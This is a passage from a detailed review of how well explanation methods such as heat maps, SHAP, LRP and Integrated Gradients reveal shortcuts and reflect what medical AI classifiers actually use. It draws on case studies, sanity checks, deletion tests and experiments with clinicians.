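Tests on other scans favour the artefact explanation. When the researchers applied their networks to 759 scans from their own region of Austria, accuracy on skull-stripped scans with texture fell from 81.6% to 72.9%, while accuracy on whole heads with texture rose from 71.1% to 72.3%. This almost eliminated the advantage of skull-stripping. Brain sizes in the Austrian scans were also systematically shifted relative to those in ADNI after skull-stripping, but not before it. Skull-stripping can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy, though, because accuracy also fell for some whole-head silhouettes. With the middle threshold, it fell from 73% to 52%, which is close to guessing.

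Both views could be partly right. The network may have learned a true sign of disease, brain size, from software that measures it differently on scans from another hospital. A heat map would highlight the edge of the brain in either case. Böhle and colleagues had already listed this limitation of their own maps, which show where the evidence lies but not whether it is shrinkage, a change of shape or something else. Stripping the same scans with a second program would be more informative. If many predictions changed, the network would be responding to the software as well as to the brain.

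### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Because the disease was new, they had few images of it and often took positive images from one source and negative images from another. A network could then score well by learning to recognise the source. Joseph Janizek, who helped expose the problem, calls this "worst-case confounding" in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

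In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a system to see what it had learned. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

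They then trained networks on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but these networks also did much worse on images from elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The latter result makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

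To find out why performance had dropped, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows that authors had drawn on published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

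A second method pointed to similar cues. The researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the brightness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the transformed images to the new class, so the changes must have included most of what those classifiers used.

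Finally, the researchers altered the cues by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently. These experiments confirmed the suspicion that the highlighted regions helped cause the predictions.

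DeGrave and colleagues estimate that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. Half of the performance disappeared in new hospitals, and an unknown part of the rest comes from shortcuts that work in more than one place, which testing at another hospital would not expose. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in any hospital, and this helps to predict COVID-19 wherever more men than women have the disease.

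Heat maps of COVID-19 classifiers have also looked right when the classifier was biased. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux, who isolated the lungs before classifying the images. It reports that their LRP maps gave relevance to areas that radiologists considered important, but that their experiments still showed the classifier was affected by dataset bias.

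Researchers can find some shortcuts without explaining a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that each respond to one cue, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If a detective can separate the positive and negative images in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Sharpness would be hard to spot on a heat map because it has no particular location. However, somebody has to think of a cue before training a detective for it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which also proposes checking the data before training, warns that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 and that adding more images does not necessarily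 remove them.

### Shortcuts in health records

In a table of patient data, a shortcut often reflects how doctors treated the patient. For example, pneumonia patients with asthma had a low predicted risk because they had received intensive care. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the feature with the largest SHAP values is "doctor ordered a lactate test". Doctors order this test when they already suspect serious illness, so the classifier may be accurate but its warning would come too late to alert them. SHAP makes this shortcut easy to notice because the feature's name refers to a doctor's decision.

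A small change in the table could hide the shortcut. If the developers record only the lactate result and enter a normal value of exactly 1.0 for every untested patient, the classifier can learn that exactly 1.0 usually means no doctor was worried. The SHAP ranking would then show "lactate" at the top, which looks medically sound. The attribution would still be faithful, since the classifier does use that column, but a reader would misunderstand why the column is useful. Adding a separate feature for whether the patient was tested, and retraining the classifier, would help the developers see how much of the performance comes from the doctors' suspicion.

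### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Tinauer and colleagues already knew that processing a scan can affect what a network learns, and DeGrave and colleagues were looking for confounding. A developer at a hospital may not suspect either problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would help such a developer.

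Researchers planted three shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise this age group by the tag. To test whether it had, they added the tag to images that the network had placed in other groups. If more than 85% of these images moved to the tagged group, they classed the network as relying on the shortcut. They used networks for which this figure stayed below 10% for every shortcut as the normal comparison.

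The researchers tested four kinds of heat map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They also tested a method that measures a network's reliance on a concept the user chooses, and one that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. They did not test SHAP, LRP or deep Taylor decomposition.

When the researchers knew what to look for, the heat maps could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. To imitate a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut, they compared explanations from the faulty and normal networks on images without the shortcut. None of the methods reliably distinguished the two kinds of network. This is expected for the tag, because a heat map can't highlight something that isn't in the image. The heat maps also produced false alarms, suggesting that a normal network relied on a shortcut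 it did not use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the faulty classifiers. In the warned group, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts. The study did not use medical images, and a radiologist might notice an odd heat map on an X-ray that these participants would have missed. But radiologists have no special training in spotting blurred backgrounds or the side effects of image software.

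*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative result is. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task. Even if a method scores well, people who look at its explanations might not notice the shortcut.

The clinical cases fit these experiments. Every whole-head scan contains a skull, and side markers are common on chest X-rays, so anyone who made a few heat maps had a good chance of seeing them highlighted. A tag that appears on one image in a hundred would be much easier to miss. Developers can improve their chances of finding such a tag by making heat maps for unusual images, such as those from a rarely used scanner, and for cases the classifier gets wrong.

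### What published cases leave out

Published cases are a poor guide to how often attributions find shortcuts. Suppose 100 research groups each train a classifier that relies on a shortcut, and 20 of them discover it from heat maps. Those 20 have a striking result to publish. The other 80 see nothing wrong, and some of them publish their maps as evidence that the classifier is sound. A reader who counts the known cases would find 20 successes and no failures, whether the maps had worked for 20 groups out of 100 or 20 out of 1,000.

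Researchers can also read almost any map as evidence that the method works. They can take relevance on the hippocampus as confirmation that the network has learned the disease, and relevance on the skull as a fault that the method has exposed. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review of 75 studies, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) note that the correct explanation is typically unavailable for comparison. They add that LRP can be difficult to tune, which gives researchers some room to choose a map that looks right.

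Cases in which researchers found a fault without heat maps are more informative, because they would have known about it whatever the maps looked like. DeGrave and colleagues first saw their network fail on data from Spain, and their maps then highlighted cues that they could confirm by experiment. Bassi and Attux also found bias by experiment, but their maps matched what radiologists expected.

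## Tests in which the right explanation is known or approximated

Researchers can avoid the limits of published case studies by running tests in which they know at least part of the right answer. They can erase what a network has learned and check that its explanations change, or add known evidence to the data and check that the explanations identify it. They can also ask experts to mark the disease, or remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. Many of these experiments left out Shapley values, deep Taylor decomposition or both, and a result for one method is weak evidence about another.

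### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

Replacing all the trained weights of a pneumonia network with random numbers would erase what it had learned, so a heat map that still looked the same could not have been showing what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on photographs, in 17 stages from the output down, and compared the new heat map with the original at each stage. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

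In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same heat maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heat maps could not explain the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

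The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but discards negative values, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

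Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after many stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but it fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. Both methods multiply by the pixel's own value when the reference image is black, so on a chest X-ray the black area outside the body would get zero whatever the weights were, and the bright ribs could still stand out. A reader who looked only at the shapes in the map might not notice that the network had been randomised.

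Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP or deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and colleagues later ran a similar test on the positive-weight rule. Randomising the later layers barely changed the rule's maps, as expected, since those maps converge.

### Why a good explanation might fail the test

A method may fail a sanity check because of the test images rather than a flaw in the method. If a photograph contains one bird on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of the bird, because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient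 both passed this version of the test. The paper still accepts that a method whose maps don't depend on the model is useless for finding the model's faults.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants scored badly when weights were random but did well in another test, which replaced parts of an image with a blurred copy and measured the effect on the output. In the blurring test, these methods clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Several of the researchers helped to develop LRP, so they have a stake in the outcome.

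One reason is that the randomisation test rewards noise. Researchers often compare the two maps with a measure of structural similarity that includes the term

(2 × covariance of the maps + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the term is close to zero. A method that covered every X-ray with fresh random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score, although its maps would contain no information. The gradients of deep networks are themselves noisy, which may account for part of their success.

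The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the black area around a patient's chest, the upper layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map has to leave that area blank in both cases. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores. The model had changed less than users of the test assume, so the explanation shouldn't change completely either.

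These are good reasons not to rank methods by their randomisation scores, but they are less convincing as a defence of a map that stays the same after every weight has changed. They also don't apply to the finding that the positive-weight rule gives nearly the same map for two different classes, because that comparison used the intact network. A map that doesn't depend on the weights is still a serious warning, but passing the test proves little, because random dots can also pass it.

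### Planting the evidence

Researchers who create the data themselves know which features carry the signal. Wilming and colleagues (2022) did this in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, using simple images that contained suppressors, like the sensor that records only noise. They counted a feature as important only if it had a statistical association with the label. Their experiment is unusual because it covered both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. Most of the methods they tested could not distinguish important features from suppressors.

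But a classifier that subtracts the noise sensor does use it, so under this definition of importance a method can fail because it describes the classifier correctly. The result is a strong reason not to use an attribution to find where a disease shows up in the data, though it doesn't show that the methods misrepresent what a classifier computes.

Oliveira and colleagues made this kind of test more realistic by adding artificial lesions to MRI scans of the brain. Popular explanation methods performed very differently on the same network, and their performance depended on what the network had been trained on beforehand. The researchers knew where each lesion was, but not which part of it the network used.

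In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested language models that read a case and return only a probability for each permitted answer. He used a program to generate 300 short emergency-department cases, split equally between immediate, urgent and non-urgent. Each case contained one or two planted sentences that determined the urgency, such as a report of dangerously low blood pressure, and two neutral sentences about the patient's history. A third of the cases also included an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, for example that the family was extremely worried.

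To score an explanation, Delaunay counted the words in the decisive sentences. If there were 15, he took the 15 words that the method ranked highest and counted how many came from those sentences. The table gives the results for a small model with 0.8 billion weights, using only cases it classified correctly. The model separately predicted which of the three levels applied and whether the patient needed immediate care. Leave-one-out, the simplest method, deletes one word at a time.

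| Method | Decisive sentences, three levels | Decisive sentences, yes/no | Alarming sentence, three levels | Alarming sentence, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55.1% | 56.1% | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| LIME | 50.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 48.3% | 48.7% | 14.4% | 18.9% |
| Random ranking | 32.5% | 33.5% | 25.9% | 24.9% |

KernelSHAP does better than chance, but about half of its top-ranked words come from elsewhere. Those words aren't necessarily wrong. In the sentence "The patient has been seizing continuously for over five minutes", the model may use only "seizing" and "continuously". A faithful ranking would then put words from other sentences above "has" and "been", and would score lower as a result. The model may also use words that the designer didn't intend. For a case with this sentence, KernelSHAP gave 0.27 to "seizing" and 0.22 to "emergency", which came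 from the opening statement that the woman had arrived at the emergency department. Ranking "emergency" highly was correct if the model relied on it.

A more accurate model gave a similar result. This version, with 4 billion weights, classified 98% of the cases correctly, and 57% of its top-ranked words came from the decisive sentences, though the 57% figure is based on only 12 cases.

### Planted rules

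Delaunay's other experiment comes closer to controlling what the model computes. He took routine notes that the models rated as immediate with a probability below 2%, and instructed the models to rate a note as immediate if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a model followed the instruction, the probability rose to about 98%, and deleting the code word brought it back below 1%. The four largest models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of tests, and the smallest in only 34%. Delaunay scored explanations for four of the five models, using only the tests in which the model had followed the instruction. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words.

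| Rule | Tests | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 28 | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 28 | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 26 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Leave-one-out did best on the triage cases but works poorly here when a note contains several code words and one is enough. Deleting "velvet" changes nothing if "cobalt" remains, so both words can look unimportant. Shapley values also average over sets that lack both words, where adding either one raises the probability from almost nothing to 98%. Leave-one-out could have the same problem with a patient who has two findings that each call for immediate care.

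KernelSHAP finds the words but can't identify the rule, because it splits the credit equally whether the rule requires one of them or both. Measuring the interaction between the two words separates the rules. It is the probability with both words, minus the probability with each word alone, plus the probability with neither (taken here as zero):

- If either word is enough, the interaction is 98 − 98 − 98 + 0 = −98.
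- If both are necessary, it is 98 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 98.

Delaunay averaged the difference that a word makes to the classifier's output over different sets of the other words. On the probability scale, this recovered the rule in 82% of tests when either of two words could satisfy it and in 57% when any of three could. On the log-odds scale, it did so in 100% and 89%, because once one word has brought the probability close to 1, a second can raise it only slightly. For rules that required both words, the probability scale was slightly better, at 100% against 92%.

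KernelSHAP's perfect scores on code words are encouraging, but a doctor's note rarely contains one word that moves a prediction by nearly 100 points. The evidence is spread over many words that each matter a little. Delaunay did not test deep Taylor decomposition.

### Comparing heat maps with experts' outlines

For real images, researchers often use an expert's outline of the disease as a substitute for the right explanation. Two prominent studies did this for chest X-rays, though neither tested Shapley values. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) tested eight methods on how well they located the disease, whether randomising the classifier's weights changed their maps, and whether the maps were consistent. Every method failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta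 et al., 2022) found that all seven methods it tested located diseases less well than a radiologist.

Comparing a map with an outline of the diseased area tests whether the map points a doctor to the right place (localisation) and whether it looks plausible, but it can't establish faithfulness, which is whether the map shows what the network used. A low score may mean that the map misrepresents what the network used, or that the network used something outside the outline. A high score is ambiguous too, because a map that highlights the diseased lung would overlap well with the outline even if the network relied on a hospital marker.

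The fullest comparison that includes deep Taylor decomposition is *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021), which tested 14 heat-map methods, none of them based on Shapley values. The researchers trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, and active wet macular degeneration (in which fluid collects in or under the retina) in cross-sectional scans. For each task they trained five networks of each of two designs, and averaged the maps of the five networks with the same design.

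One test compared explanation maps with experts' outlines on 81 photographs and 52 scans, all correctly classified. The measure, Dice loss, is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad matched the outlines best for diabetic retinopathy. For macular degeneration, guided backpropagation again came first on average, but deep Taylor decomposition and five LRP settings were not significantly worse.

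The maps also suggested why a faithful explanation could score badly. The networks seemed to recognise large pools of fluid by their boundaries, so the maps were hollow in the middle. Suppose a pool covers a square of 10 by 10 pixels and the network uses only the 36 pixels on its edge. A map that highlights exactly those pixels is perfectly faithful, but its Dice loss is

1 − (2 × 36) / (36 + 100) = 0.47

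The networks also appeared to use the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, which the experts had not outlined. Fluid changes the shape of the fovea, so its shape is probably a real sign of the disease.

Guided backpropagation did surprisingly well, given that it had failed the randomisation test. Ayhan and colleagues mention that it is insensitive to the class of an object but recommend it as a starting point for retinal images. Many of the lesions are small spots that contrast with the tissue around them, so a method that behaves like an edge detector might highlight them even if the network had learned nothing. Comparing the outlines with maps from an untrained network would help to settle this. The overlap scores are also somewhat too high for every method, because the researchers enlarged the highlighted regions and chose the setting that best matched the same outlines used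 for scoring.

Methods can rank differently when experts grade their heat maps than when the maps are compared with experts' outlines. Ayhan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which three experts graded heat maps of retinal scans from 0 to 5 for clinical relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition got the best grades, slightly ahead of guided backpropagation, partly because its maps covered the disease well and contained little noise. It did less well when Ayhan and colleagues measured how much the maps overlapped with experts' outlines.

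### Removing the highest-ranked features

A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. If an explanation correctly identifies the most important features, removing them should change the prediction more than removing other features. Ayhan and colleagues divided each eye photograph into 64 patches and ranked the patches by how much relevance each contained. They then replaced the patches with random noise, four at a time, and recorded how quickly the predicted probability of disease fell. They also treated the experts' outlines as a heat map to test whether the network depended on what the experts had marked.

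On the photographs, removing patches in the experts' order lowered the probability about as well as following the better heat maps. On the scans of macular degeneration, the experts' order worked only at first. Once the marked fluid was gone, the remaining patches had no meaningful order and the probability levelled off. Following the heat maps lowered it further, which supports the suspicion that the networks used more than the fluid.

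The next table shows how four of the 14 methods rank by overlap with the outlines and by the deletion test. Many methods with neighbouring ranks do not differ significantly.

| Method | Retinopathy, overlap | Retinopathy, deletion | Macular degeneration, overlap | Macular degeneration, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
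| Deep Taylor decomposition | 7 | 12 | 7 | 4 |

On the photographs, SmoothGrad ranked second for agreement with the experts and last for its effect on the network. Integrated Gradients showed almost the reverse on the scans. Deep Taylor decomposition ranked in the middle for overlap on both tasks, but its deletion rank moved from 12th to 4th, so a hospital couldn't infer its faithfulness on one kind of image from its results on another.

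Guided backpropagation's strong result in the deletion test is consistent with its failure with random weights. If a network relies on conspicuous lesions, a map of conspicuous spots will pass a deletion test even if the map would look the same for any network. Such a map wouldn't help a developer check whether the network had learned to rely on something else.

### The unrealistic inputs that removal creates

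Deletion tests have the same weakness as the marginal rule for Shapley values, because they run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Ayhan and colleagues compared the methods after ten steps, when noise had replaced 40 of the 64 patches in each photograph. A network's probability might fall because the lesions were gone or because most of the image was meaningless. Comparing the drop with the effect of removing random patches helps, but noise in the middle of the retina may affect a network's output more than noise near the edge.

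Delaunay's triage cases indicate roughly how large this effect is. He removed between 1% and 50% of the words and averaged the fall in the probability of the model's answer. In one version he deleted the words, and in the other he replaced them with a placeholder.

| Order of removal | Deleted words | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 45.3 points | 42.6 points |
| Random | 5.6 points | 11.1 points |

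These figures are for the three-level question. The placeholder doubled the effect of removing random words, probably because the unfamiliar symbol itself affected the model's output. A weak method could look better than it is for the same reason. KernelSHAP did far better than random removal in both versions, but it has an advantage in this kind of test because it calculates its values by removing words and measuring how the probability changes. If the attribution and the test remove words in the same way, they share any error that the removal causes.

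Replacing part of an image with a blurred copy, as Binder and colleagues did, gives a more natural picture than replacing it with noise. Researchers can also retrain the network on altered images so that the test images resemble its training data, but they are then testing a different network, as with the Alzheimer's silhouettes.

### Hospital records

In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen cases for each task.

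Their score is high if removing the features an explanation ranks high lowers the predicted probability a lot and removing the others lowers it little. If the first removal lowers the probability by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, the score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36. They then counted how often each method beat the others. The Chefer method combines a network's attention weights with their gradients, so it applied to only six combinations. GIM is a recent gradient method designed for language models.

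| Method | Beats a random ranking | Beats KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

KernelSHAP always found some signal, while three of the other methods sometimes found none. But Integrated Gradients and the Chefer method usually did better than KernelSHAP, perhaps because it can try only a small sample of the feature sets in a long hospital record. GIM and DeepLIFT also have access to the inside of the network but usually did worse than KernelSHAP, so that access was not enough by itself. The study did not include deep Taylor decomposition. The counts also give equal weight to narrow and clear wins, and to good and bad models. One of the nine combinations was a transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy,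 while the other two networks reached about 58%.

Fan and colleagues call KernelSHAP computationally infeasible for such data because explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take an estimated 300 hours, or about eight seconds per patient. That is an obstacle for a developer who wants to study a whole population, but a doctor who needs an explanation for one patient could wait eight seconds. The better reason to prefer Integrated Gradients or the Chefer method here is that they were more faithful on most of the tasks.

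Integrated Gradients did much less well on another kind of clinical data. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) studied a language model that detects dementia from speech transcripts and was right on 83% of 48 test transcripts. They used Integrated Gradients to find the words that counted most towards dementia, hid those words from the model and measured the change in its prediction. The effects were weak, and sometimes the predicted probability of dementia rose instead of falling.

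Many of the highlighted words came from the picture that participants were asked to describe or from the transcribers' conventions. Hiding the highlighted words in the deletion test did not consistently weaken the prediction, so a clinician could not safely conclude from them that the model had learned a shortcut. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also computed SHAP values for the transcripts to see whether the pattern of highlighted words depended on the method. They did not run the deletion test on those values, so the poor result applies only to Integrated Gradients, and the faithfulness of SHAP on this model is unknown.

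All of these tests assume that the developer is honest, but researchers have shown that someone can deliberately make an explanation look harmless.

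## Experiments with clinicians who are shown explanations

Even a faithful explanation helps patients only if it leads a clinician to make better decisions. Researchers test this by measuring four outcomes: trust (how far clinicians say they would rely on a system), acceptance (how often they follow its advice), diagnostic accuracy (how often their final answer is right), and how often they reject wrong advice. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

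Suppose a doctor working alone is correct for 70 of 100 patients, and a classifier is correct for 80. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow every recommendation, the doctor's trust and acceptance rise and accuracy improves to 80%, but the doctor no longer rejects any of the 20 wrong recommendations. At a hospital where the classifier is correct for only 50 of 100 patients, following every recommendation would lower the doctor's accuracy to 50%.

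### Trust and acceptance

Clinicians often say they like explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection for trustworthy cardiac*, 12 cardiologists read SHAP-based reports on normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 saw the same reports, so the survey had no comparison with the prediction alone. It also did not measure whether the reports helped them read heartbeats more accurately.

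*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared clinicians' ratings of a model's output with and without an explanation, and found no clear benefit from the explanation. Between 57% and 74% of the answers about the output alone were positive. Adding the explanation did not significantly change the clinicians' satisfaction, their trust or their understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. It came closest to a significant benefit when they were unsure how to proceed (p = 0.056). Clinicians who most wanted to know which features contributed to the output found the output alone less helpful for making safe decisions.

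Reviews also find mixed results. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that explanations could raise trust if they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but could have no effect or lower it if they were confusing or hard to take in. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision* (2025) covers 31 studies, most of them on SHAP or Grad-CAM. Explanations generally increased trust but often increased mental effort too.

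More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. In a thesis from the University of Pavia, Orlowska gave clinicians advice, with explanations, on whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. The clinicians followed the advice 86% of the time, although only half of the predictions were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians must have followed at least 72% of the wrong recommendations, even if they followed every correct one. This doesn't show that the explanations caused the errors, because the clinicians might have followed the predictions just as often without them. The clinicians found SHAP more comprehensible and helpful than the alternative, a decision tree, but a favourable rating can reveal little about the decisions people make.

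### Forecasting low blood oxygen during surgery

A drop in blood oxygen during an operation can harm the patient's heart and brain. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a boosted-tree classifier that forecasts such drops and was built using records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. Before an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower at any point. During the operation, it estimates the risk for the next five minutes.

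Anaesthetists see the risk as a multiple of the normal odds, along with the features that contributed most. In one example, the odds are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4 and all other factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. Each multiplier is the exponential of a Shapley value on the log-odds scale, because contributions that add on that scale multiply on the odds scale.

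Five anaesthetists tested Prescience on recorded operations. They estimated the risk for 198 patients before surgery and at 523 moments during surgery. Each anaesthetist saw its risk estimate and explanation for about half of the tasks and only the patient's data for the rest. The researchers swapped the halves between two groups, so nobody judged the same task twice. The table gives the AUCs.

| | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
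|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both gains are large, but the experiment can't show that the explanations caused them, because the anaesthetists always saw the risk score and the explanation together. Anyone who had just copied the score would have reached 0.83 and 0.81, which is better than the assisted anaesthetists did. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded them to take the score seriously, or may have given them bad reasons to adjust it.

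The p-values, below 0.0001 for both gains, come from resampling the tasks, so they don't measure how much the benefit would vary among other anaesthetists. The five who took part also seem to have co-authored the paper, and may have been more willing than a typical colleague to use the system.

Lundberg and colleagues checked whether the explanations were roughly faithful to the model. They replaced a feature with values from other records and measured how much the model's output changed. These changes closely matched the Shapley values (R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for inhaled oxygen). But the Shapley values were also calculated by replacing features, so the two measures could share an error.

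The paper claims that Prescience could help American anaesthetists anticipate another 2.4 million episodes a year, assuming that they now anticipate 15% of episodes. Lundberg and colleagues add that many of these episodes may be preventable, because drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control account for 20% of the prediction. This reasoning treats a factor's share of the prediction as its share of the cause, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could prevent an episode.

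### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Measuring the effect of an explanation requires a comparison with the prediction alone. In a 2025 experiment, surgeons and physicians saw a recommendation alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Comparing each condition with the one before it isolates the effect of adding the plot and then the clinical explanation. But if the plot makes clinicians follow the recommendation more often, patients benefit only when the recommendation is right.

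Studies of medical images have used similar comparisons. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the heat map was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

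The same review describes a trial that randomly assigned 118 people to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME or counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence of how a radiologist would respond to an LRP map.

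*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. Explained advice made participants' screening decisions more accurate, but the advice came from a mock-up algorithm, and the study included only cases in which it was correct. If advice is always correct, anything that makes people follow it more often also makes them more accurate, even a meaningless explanation. The result therefore shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, which is useful if doctors are ignoring an accurate system, but not that they help anyone tell good advice from bad. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

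Explanations written by language models have also had mixed results. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. The written explanations could increase people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Digital Health Insights, describing what may be the same experiment, reports that explanations made no significant difference to physicians' accuracy but made their confidence better match whether they were right. That could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion. Fluent paragraphs are very different from a SHAP plot, so these findings don't apply directly to the four techniques.

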